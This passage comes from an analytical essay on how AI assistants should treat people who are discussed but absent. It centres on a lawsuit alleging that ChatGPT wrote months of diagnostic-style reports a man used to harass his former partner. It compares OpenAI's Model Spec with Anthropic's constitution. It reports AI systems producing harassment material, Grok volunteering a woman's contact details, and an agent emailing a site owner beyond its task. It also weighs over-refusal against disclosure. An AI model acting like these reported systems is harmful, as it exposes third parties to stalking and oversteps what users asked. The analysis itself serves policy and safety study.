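A request for a report on a named person is, by itself, weak evidence that the user means harm. People often ask an assistant to help them understand a breakup. In July 2025 Doe, worried about the man's mental state, sent him a prompt asking for a clinical analysis of one of his emails. He replied that he had already adapted an earlier copy of her prompt. A similar request could therefore come from Doe trying to get the man to a doctor or from the man trying to humiliate her. Doe now wants the court to stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people. Read literally, that restriction would also cover her own prompt.

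The later requests were more revealing. One report about Doe ended with an offer to prepare a PDF "for distribution". Someone trying to understand a breakup rarely needs a version to distribute. In terms of contextual integrity, the recipient of the information had changed from the man to the people Doe knew and worked with.

Such signs add up, as Youens's five orders to Docusearch did. To use invented figures, suppose that 5 of every 1,000 people who ask for a report on a former partner mean harm, so the odds are 1 to 199. If harmful users are 4 times as likely as the rest to keep asking for new reports, the odds for someone who does so rise to 4 to 199. If they are also 20 times as likely to want copies for the former partner's colleagues, the odds for someone who does both are 80 to 199, a probability of about 29%.

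Multiplying the odds like this is correct only if the signs are independent. An obsessive but harmless man might both write many reports and send them to everyone he knows, so counting both signs in full would overstate the danger. A long history also contains more phrases that look alarming out of context, such as the title about fetal suffocation.

Unlike the others, the task in the last row of the timeline adds almost no harm by itself. The man allegedly asked ChatGPT to convert a sentence into Base64, a text encoding that programmers use all the time and anyone can reverse with a free tool. But the sentence said that Doe had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive, and he sent the result to her and her family. An assistant that considered only added harm would see no reason to refuse, and could miss one of the strongest signs of danger in the history.

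### What memory adds

An assistant without memory would have missed the sequence, but Doe says GPT-4o had memory across conversations, which OpenAI promoted as making ChatGPT more helpful. A developer that uses a man's history to help him continue his research has less excuse for ignoring that history when he asks for another document attacking his former partner.

But memory can also make an assistant worse at judging a user. In an email that Doe attached to her statement, the man wrote that ChatGPT used to tell him he was "metabolically broken", but accepted his findings after "thousands of hours" of input. His account may be unreliable, but that much input could plausibly have had this effect. Nearly everything the assistant remembered about Doe probably came from him, including his claim that she was the abuser. According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards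 could become less reliable in long conversations.

A developer could therefore have a separate model check the conversation history when a user repeatedly asks for material about one person. It would need to read the actual messages, because a summary by the model that had been talking with the user might repeat the user's version of events. The check could run only when a request raised a concern, so that OpenAI would not have to examine every private conversation equally closely.

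Even a complete memory of the conversations would not include Doe's November report or the August flag. OpenAI would have to connect those records to the account. A reviewer could then stop the model from writing about Doe without adding her complaint to a conversation that her stalker can read.

### Tarasoff and the duty to protect

Therapists faced a similar problem before AI companies did. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police briefly detained the patient and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her about two months later.

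In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists can have a duty to protect an identifiable victim. The duty arises when a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to that person. The therapist must then take reasonable care to protect the victim, for example by warning them or calling the police.

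Critics of this duty worried about confidentiality. Justice William Clark argued in dissent that the duty could lead to more violence, because patients who feared disclosure would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts. The majority accepted that confidentiality matters, but thought it had to give way when somebody's life was in danger.

The other main objection was that therapists are bad at predicting violence and would warn people about many patients who would never hurt anyone. The majority replied that it expected only reasonable professional skill, and that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. In 1985 California's legislature narrowed therapists' liability to cases where a patient had communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

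Both objections are at least as strong for an AI company. Two ChatGPT users have sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled them about privacy while "strangers" at other companies reviewed millions of conversations (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). If users expect OpenAI to report them, some may stop discussing violent thoughts with an assistant that could have encouraged them to get help. A woman planning to leave an abuser may also tell the assistant less.

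Prediction is harder because the company has so many users. Suppose 10 of every million users are planning to attack a particular person. A system that catches 9 of them but also flags 0.1% of everyone else produces about 1,000 false warnings, so fewer than 1% of the people it flags are dangerous. A therapist who has met the patient and heard a specific threat has much better evidence.

It is also unclear whether a duty like a therapist's would apply to OpenAI. In a separate case over a shooting at Florida State University, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Doe doesn't cite *Tarasoff* in her application for the emergency order. She argues that OpenAI itself exposed her to danger through its product and by restoring the account. Her argument is closer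 to the reasoning in the Docusearch case, which relied on what the broker had done rather than on a special relationship with its client.

### Four responses

An assistant or its developer can decline a task, raise a concern with the user, restrict the account, or warn the victim or the police. The earlier calculation gives a threshold for each of these responses. If *C* is the harm a response does to an innocent user, and *G* is the harm it prevents when the user is dangerous, the response is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above *C* / (*C* + *G*). With invented values, the thresholds might look like this.

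| Response | *C* | *G* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline the task | 0.5 | 20 | about 2% |
| Raise the concern | 1 | 10 | about 9% |
| Restrict the account | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Warn the victim or the police | 100 | 150 | 40% |

The assistant would have needed hardly any evidence that Doe's former partner was dangerous before declining to write a clinical report on her. Even if he was sincere, his account gave it no sound basis for scoring her integrity. It could still have helped him write about his own feelings.

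An assistant should raise the concern only if it sees some sign that something is wrong with the user or his plans. The assistant could have told the man that it had heard only his side, and that he should speak to a doctor about his fear of being watched. It should not have implied that Doe had complained, because he might have punished her for it.

Restricting an account does more damage to an innocent user, who may lose work stored there. OpenAI could limit that damage by blocking only documents about one person. By mid-November it had Doe's complaint and a report naming her that the man had sent to its staff. If both are as she describes, they seem to be enough evidence for a partial block during an investigation. Restoring a blocked account also needs care. Doe argues that OpenAI's apology convinced the man he had been right all along.

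A warning to the victim or the police needs evidence of a serious threat to an identifiable person, and a human should check that evidence first. The police may frighten or injure an innocent user, especially someone in a mental health crisis. The "violence list" could have justified a warning if it named real people and described plans to hurt them, but not if it was an outline for a novel, and the title alone doesn't show which it was.

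Doe already knew that the man was stalking her, so a general warning would have told her little. She lacked information about his plans. Dupré reports in *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her* that, according to Doe's lawyer, he had threatened her again after his release. But conversations can contain medical details and other people's secrets, so it is reasonable for a court to decide who receives them, as Kahn did. In an emergency, a company can pass on a specific threat without handing over everything else.

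### When the absent person reports the user

Most people would never learn that a stalker was using an assistant to write about them. Doe found out only because the man kept sending her his reports and copying her on his emails. She then told the company.

A report like hers can be far more informative when combined with other evidence. In the earlier example, suppose people report 3 of the 10 dangerous users and, falsely or by mistake, 0.1% of the harmless ones. Suppose also that the system's mistakes are unrelated to the reporters'.

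| Evidence | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic flag | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Report from another person | 3 | about 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Both | 2.7 | about 1 | about 73% |

Neither source is much use alone, but together they would justify urgent attention. Combining them would help less in Doe's case, because the August flag was about weapons and may have been wrong. It would also help less if people who write strange things online attract more false reports.

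False reports are a serious risk because the man could also have reported Doe. He had dozens of professional-looking documents that called her an abuser. If OpenAI blocked accounts whenever someone sent a persuasive accusation, he might have cut off her access to an assistant she was using to get help.

OpenAI can guard against this by checking a report against the account, which most outsiders cannot do. The person reporting should identify the user and supply some of the material, such as a document or a dated message. Staff can then see whether the account produced it and whether the surrounding conversation supports the complaint. Someone who has only a voicemail should still get a review, but the company would need other evidence before suspending the account for a long time. Requiring a police report would exclude victims who are afraid to contact the police.

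The user also needs a way to appeal to a reviewer who can see the earlier flags and reports, because someone who considers only the latest block could repeat the mistake allegedly made in August. The reviewer can ask him to explain the material without revealing who supplied it, though he may guess. Temporary limits would reduce the damage from a false report, and the company could give less weight to reports from someone who repeatedly sends false ones.

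Someone who reports a user should get a case number and a way to add new threats, and should be told clearly when the review is over. Doe says she got one reply, signed with a first name, and never learned whether anyone had acted. The company can answer her without disclosing the user's conversations. It should not even confirm that the user has an account, since an abuser could file a false report to find out whether his partner has been asking an assistant for help.

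## Two developers' written rules: OpenAI and Anthropic

By the time Doe complained to OpenAI, ChatGPT had allegedly been writing reports about her for months. A developer can also decide in advance how its assistant should respond to such requests. OpenAI does this in the Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, and Anthropic in a constitution for its assistant, Claude. Both companies use these documents in training.

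This section compares the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) with those in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* has since introduced a revised version, dated 29 October 2026, which groups the rules under five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI now gives privacy more prominence by stressing the exposure of private personal information when it explains what its most binding rules are for. The privacy rule therefore probably still stands, but its wording and examples may have changed.

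### OpenAI's privacy rule

OpenAI ranks its instructions by authority. *Root* rules rank highest, and neither a user nor a company building a product on OpenAI's models can override them. The privacy rule is a root rule, and it forbids the assistant to give out anyone's private or sensitive details, such as an address, even when they already appear on a web page.

What counts as private depends partly on context, and OpenAI illustrates this with examples.

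| Request | Correct response | Incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| The phone number and email of Toronto's mayor | Give the office details | Refuse because the details are private |
| The mayor's personal mobile number | Decline, and offer the office details again | Give the number |
| Estate agents in Plano, Texas | List some, with contact details | Refuse to protect their privacy |
| Every employee of a company called Acme, with home addresses, phone numbers and card details | Decline to give those details, and suggest another way to approach the company | Refuse without offering any help, or start collecting the details |

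Both of the mayor's numbers reach her, but the office number exists so that residents can call it. Estate agents also publish their numbers so that strangers will call. OpenAI counts refusing to provide the office number or an agent's number as a mistake, so its examples guard against excessive caution as well as disclosure.

OpenAI allows no "good cause" exception for restricted information, so the assistant should withhold the home addresses even though the person asking about Acme may well be telling the truth about wanting to discuss a business partnership. It would refuse a process server just as it would a stalker. The assistant can still help with a legitimate goal in another way. In a different example, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and the assistant declines but offers to help with the claim.

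In one of the incorrect responses about Acme, the assistant gathers employees' names from networking sites and works out their contact details, so the rule covers at least some aggregation. But OpenAI doesn't specify when a collection of dull facts about one person becomes private, and that is the difficult question about the profiles that research agents build.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec applies what it calls "contextual integrity" to what a model remembers or finds in files and tool results, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. In Cornelißen's example, a user has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. The same reasoning could easily protect an absent person, but in this example it protects the user.

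### Material the user supplies

The privacy rule has an exception for information the user provides. If someone uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, the assistant should make it and assume that the user has the right to share the file. OpenAI reasons that the assistant adds very little risk, because the user already has the information and ordinary software could rearrange it.

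Even under this exception, the assistant must not add private details, fill in missing ones or fetch a document from a link. It could sort the directory, for example, but not look up graduates' missing phone numbers.

The reasoning works less well when the user wants the assistant to draw conclusions. Suppose a man pastes in three years of his former partner's posts and asks for a summary of where she goes each week. He already has every post, and OpenAI lists summarising among the permitted tasks. But a summary can add a great deal, as Chen and colleagues found when their system inferred a volunteer's regular journey from old posts about hobbies and restaurants. OpenAI's wording supports either refusing the man because the routine is a new private fact or allowing the summary because he supplied all the material.

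### Assuming good intentions

When a request is ambiguous, OpenAI wants the assistant to assume good intentions and to refuse only if a rule requires it. The main exception is when users reveal that they plan something illicit.

Under OpenAI's rules, if a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the assistant should calculate it, since this is school geometry. If the user adds that he wants to buy enough explosives to build one, the assistant should refuse to do the same calculation. The answer adds almost no harm in either case, but OpenAI reasons that helping someone who has announced such a plan would implicitly endorse it.

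OpenAI's exception for supplied material permits encoding a user's own text, such as the sentence that Doe's former partner allegedly asked ChatGPT to encode. But the exception doesn't override OpenAI's other rules, so an assistant that recognised the sentence as part of a harassment campaign should still have declined.

OpenAI also forbids the assistant to ask about a user's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking the first user whether he means to build a bomb would break this rule. When the question is about a person, the assistant has less need to find out who is dangerous, because the privacy rule withholds home addresses from everyone.

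### How Anthropic weighs harm

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should follow, such as users, from others whose interests it should consider. An absent person belongs to the second group. They also write that unhelpfulness is never trivially "safe", so Claude can't assume that a refusal has no downside.

The constitution lists a few things Claude must never do, such as help build weapons that could cause mass casualties. Giving out a home address is not on the list, so Claude has to weigh the harm against the benefit. The table applies the main factors to a private person's address.

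| Factor | A private person's address |
|---|---|
| How likely harm is, given the plausible reasons for asking | Unlikely for any one asker |
| How severe and reversible it would be, and how many people it would affect | Possibly fatal, usually for one person or household |
| How much Claude's help adds to what is freely available | Little if the address is on a campaign website, but a lot if it is in one obscure court file |
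| Whether the answer is general or gives detailed instructions | A single fact, but ready to use |
| Whether the people at risk have consented | Almost certainly not |
| How directly Claude would contribute | A stalker would do the harm, using what Claude supplied |
| Signs of harmful intent in the conversation | None in the bare request |

The factors come without weights, which was also Diamantis's complaint about contextual integrity.

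Since Claude usually can't check who is asking, Anthropic recommends imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best response to the whole group. The earlier calculation with 1,000 senders follows this reasoning. Some tasks are too dangerous to help with even if only one sender in a thousand, or in a million, could use them to hurt somebody, while others are fine even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would let them do so little.

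A user's reason may change Claude's answer even if Claude can't verify it. Claude can say more about the maximum doses of a medicine if there is good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people pretend to be doctors. A stated reason can also count against the user. Claude should help a user reset the password to a bank account, but not if he says the account is his grandmother's and he wants her money.

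Anthropic holds Claude to a stricter standard for actions it takes without instructions. This would count heavily against volunteering a woman's phone number and her relatives' addresses, as Grok did, when the user had asked only where she lived. It would also count against the agent that researched and emailed a website's owner because a file wouldn't load. OpenAI has agents work within an agreed scope and requires them to ask before going beyond it, even if going further seems to be in the user's interest.

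When Claude declines, it should say so rather than secretly give a worse answer. It doesn't always have to explain why, and it should avoid lecturing people or assuming bad intent on little evidence. It can also help with part of the task or suggest a safer way to reach the same goal. In the case of the old friend, Claude could help write a letter without mentioning stalkers.

Anthropic also reminds Claude that it is not the only safeguard against misuse, because Anthropic, the companies that build on Claude and society at large have others. This is a sensible reason not to refuse every request that carries a remote risk. It is more convincing for harassment that continues for months, when staff have time to notice and suspend the account, than for revealing an address, which can't be undone. OpenAI similarly relies on its usage policies and human reviewers to deal with some misuse, and the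 reviewers may refer an imminent threat of serious violence to the police.

### Four requests under both documents

The table gives what seem the most natural readings of the two texts. The models themselves may behave differently.

| Request | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Find a private person's home address | Decline, whatever the reason | No fixed answer, but the severity of the harm favours declining or helping to pass on a message |
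| Compile a profile of a named job candidate | Leave out private details, with no clear rule for the profile as a whole | Probably help with the work history and leave out the rest |
| Sort a membership list, supplied by the user, by home town | Do it | Probably do it, unless something suggests danger |
| Work out a named ex-partner's weekly routine | Decline | Decline in nearly every case |

The documents differ most on whether the model may search for the person's address. Suppose a firm of process servers builds a tool on Claude and says only its licensed staff can use it. Claude's constitution says Claude should respect such firms' reasonable product decisions, so Claude might search for the address. A model that followed OpenAI's rules could not, because the rule against it is a root rule, which no customer can override.

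A job candidate who has sent in a CV expects the employer to check her degree and previous jobs, but not to read her sister's posts or learn which church she attends. Both documents support checking the CV and leaving out her home address and medical history. They are less clear about her running times or old restaurant reviews, which are harmless individually. Under the constitution, Claude could consider what the whole profile would add and whether she had agreed to it. OpenAI's appeal to context allows the same reasoning but doesn't require it. Under either document, the request is easier to handle if the recruiter asks about particular claims on the CV instead of everything online.

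The membership list is the easiest of the four for OpenAI, since it closely resembles the alumni directory. The constitution would probably lead to the same result if the members belong to a choir. If they belong to a support group for people who have left violent partners, Claude has more reason to hesitate, but refusing would achieve little, because a spreadsheet can sort the towns in seconds. If the list doesn't include home towns, the user is asking for a search, so OpenAI's exception no longer applies, and Claude would have to weigh the request as a new lookup for every member.

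Under both documents, the assistant would refuse to find out the ex-partner's routine, but for different reasons. OpenAI's rule depends on the information being private, so the assistant doesn't need to decide whether the user is dangerous. Claude would consider how badly the woman could be hurt, whether she had consented and who else might send that message. Some users have a harmless need, such as arranging when to collect a child. Either assistant could help them write to the other parent or read the custody agreement.

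The result may change if the user pastes in the woman's posts, because OpenAI's exception for supplied material could then become a loophole. Under Anthropic's constitution, the assistant would still have to consider how much it would add. Case-by-case judgement works better here than a rule written for directories.

### A fixed rule or a judgement each time

A fixed rule lets people know what to expect. A woman in hiding has no say when someone asks an assistant where she lives, so she benefits from a rule that withholds her address from everyone. Outsiders can also check whether the assistant follows the rule by asking for addresses and counting how many it gives. Askell and colleagues concede these advantages and add that clear rules make a model harder to manipulate.

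The last advantage is especially important for address requests. If a survivor's story is enough to get an address, a stalker will soon learn to tell it. OpenAI makes the same point about persuasion when it forbids political messages tailored to a particular person, even for a user who asks to be persuaded, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

When the harm is large, it is hard to judge askers' stories well enough to do better than refusing everyone. In the earlier example with 1,000 askers and *H* at 500, an assistant that believes 60% of the honest askers and gives them the address does 597 units of good. If it also believes more than about 24% of the harmful askers, refusing everyone would be better.

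But a rule gives the wrong result in some cases. Under OpenAI's rule, the assistant refuses the process server, whose purpose the law recognises, and the survivor who wants to know whether her abuser has moved nearby. The rule can also permit too much. An assistant that protects home addresses but treats workplaces as public might have given Youens Boyer's work address, which he paid Docusearch to find. The assistant could consider the context and protect her workplace too, but that would take the judgement the rule was supposed to replace.

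Examples help only if they cover difficult cases. Mowshowitz criticises many of the examples added in October 2026 because their answers are obvious for several reasons. The older Acme example has a similar weakness. Nearly anyone would refuse to hand over a whole workforce's credit card numbers, so the example doesn't help an assistant decide whether to tell a user which town one employee lives in.

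Askell and colleagues also object to strict rules because they think that teaching a model a narrow behaviour can change how it acts much more widely. If Claude always had to recommend professional help when people discussed their feelings, even when this didn't help them, it might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the user. A rule against discussing private individuals could similarly make a model defensive about ordinary questions on landlords and co-workers. Askell and colleagues present their view of how training generalises as their current understanding, and the effect may be smaller when the model has learned the reasons for a rule.

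Anthropic also accepts that rules make sense when mistakes would do serious harm, when judgement may be unreliable or when flexibility would reward manipulation. Requests for a private person's home address or a former partner's routine seem to meet all three conditions, so even by Anthropic's reasoning there is a good case for a fixed rule on both. Anthropic gives Claude more specific guidelines alongside the constitution, so it could add such a rule without abandoning its general approach. The case is much weaker for a job candidate's profile, where the right answer depends on what the employer wants to know.

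### Asking what the information is for

Both documents let a user's stated purpose affect the answer, but a user can easily lie about it to get someone's address. Asking for a reason also makes honest people explain why they want to find a cousin. Some will find the question insulting, and a survivor may not want to tell a company what happened to her. The laws that require a purpose check at least penalize lying, which a chatbot can't do.

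A stated harmful purpose is better evidence than a stated harmless one, because a stalker has an obvious motive to pose as an old friend and an old friend has no motive to do the reverse. An assistant can therefore reasonably refuse a man who says he wants to frighten his former wife, and still not trust everyone who gives a kinder reason. OpenAI admits the awkward result that a user can sometimes get information by reframing a request, but considers it impractical to withhold everything that someone might misuse.

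Asking can still be useful if the answer only affects what kind of help the user gets. When OpenAI's example assistant refuses to give the mayor's personal number, it invites the user to explain the purpose so that it can suggest an official channel. Whatever the user replies, the number stays private. An assistant could ask in the same way about a private person's address:

- The old friend could get help with a letter.
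- The process server could learn how to ask a court for another way to deliver the papers.
- The survivor could get help finding an advocate who knows how to check whether she is in danger.

The stalker would gain little by imitating any of them.

A stated purpose can also shift responsibility. Someone who invents a court case to get an address is more to blame for what follows, and the assistant less, than if nobody had asked why the address was needed. A record of the lie may later help the police. But none of this protects the person at that address, and Docusearch's owners had also relied on verbal assurances. An assistant has reason to record what a user claims, but shifting the blame is a poor reason to hand over something dangerous.

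A letter or advice about court procedure may be much less useful to the process server than the address. A service that can check court papers could reasonably give more help, but a general-purpose chatbot usually can't check them.

### Whether models follow the documents

Written rules protect absent people only if models follow them. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Cornelißen found the same admission in the October 2026 version. Askell and colleagues warn that Claude may not always live up to the constitution.

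OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an early test of the company's models. Staff gathered difficult prompts for each principle, using a mix of model-written questions and expert review. The models followed the Model Spec significantly better than OpenAI's best system from the previous May. Some of the improvement may have come from changes that made the rules easier to follow.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a broader audit. It tested 16 models from six developers, using prompts generated from more than 100 statements in the developers' published rules. The developers' own models judged whether the answers complied, and the audit found compliance gaps of up to 20%. This is a modest standard, because a model should at least satisfy its own developer's judge. But the judge may miss the same problems as the model it assesses, so a good score would not prove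 that a person was safe. The 20% figure also covers many kinds of behaviour, so it doesn't show how often models break privacy rules.

The evidence about addresses is mostly anecdotal. In 2025, ChatGPT and Claude declined Futurism's simple requests for them, as OpenAI's rule requires and Anthropic's factors would usually favor. But ChatGPT later gave Novak his own outdated contact details, and OpenAI's privacy rule has no exception for outdated information.

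A proper test of OpenAI's rule would include both requests that the assistant should refuse and requests that it should answer. Testers could ask for volunteers' home addresses using several stories, and also ask for office numbers and a sorted directory. An assistant that refused everything and one that disclosed everything would both fail. Anthropic's constitution is harder to test because it often has no single correct answer. Testers would first have to agree on what Claude should do with, for example, a candidate's profile, and some of the failures they counted might only be disagreements about that judgement.
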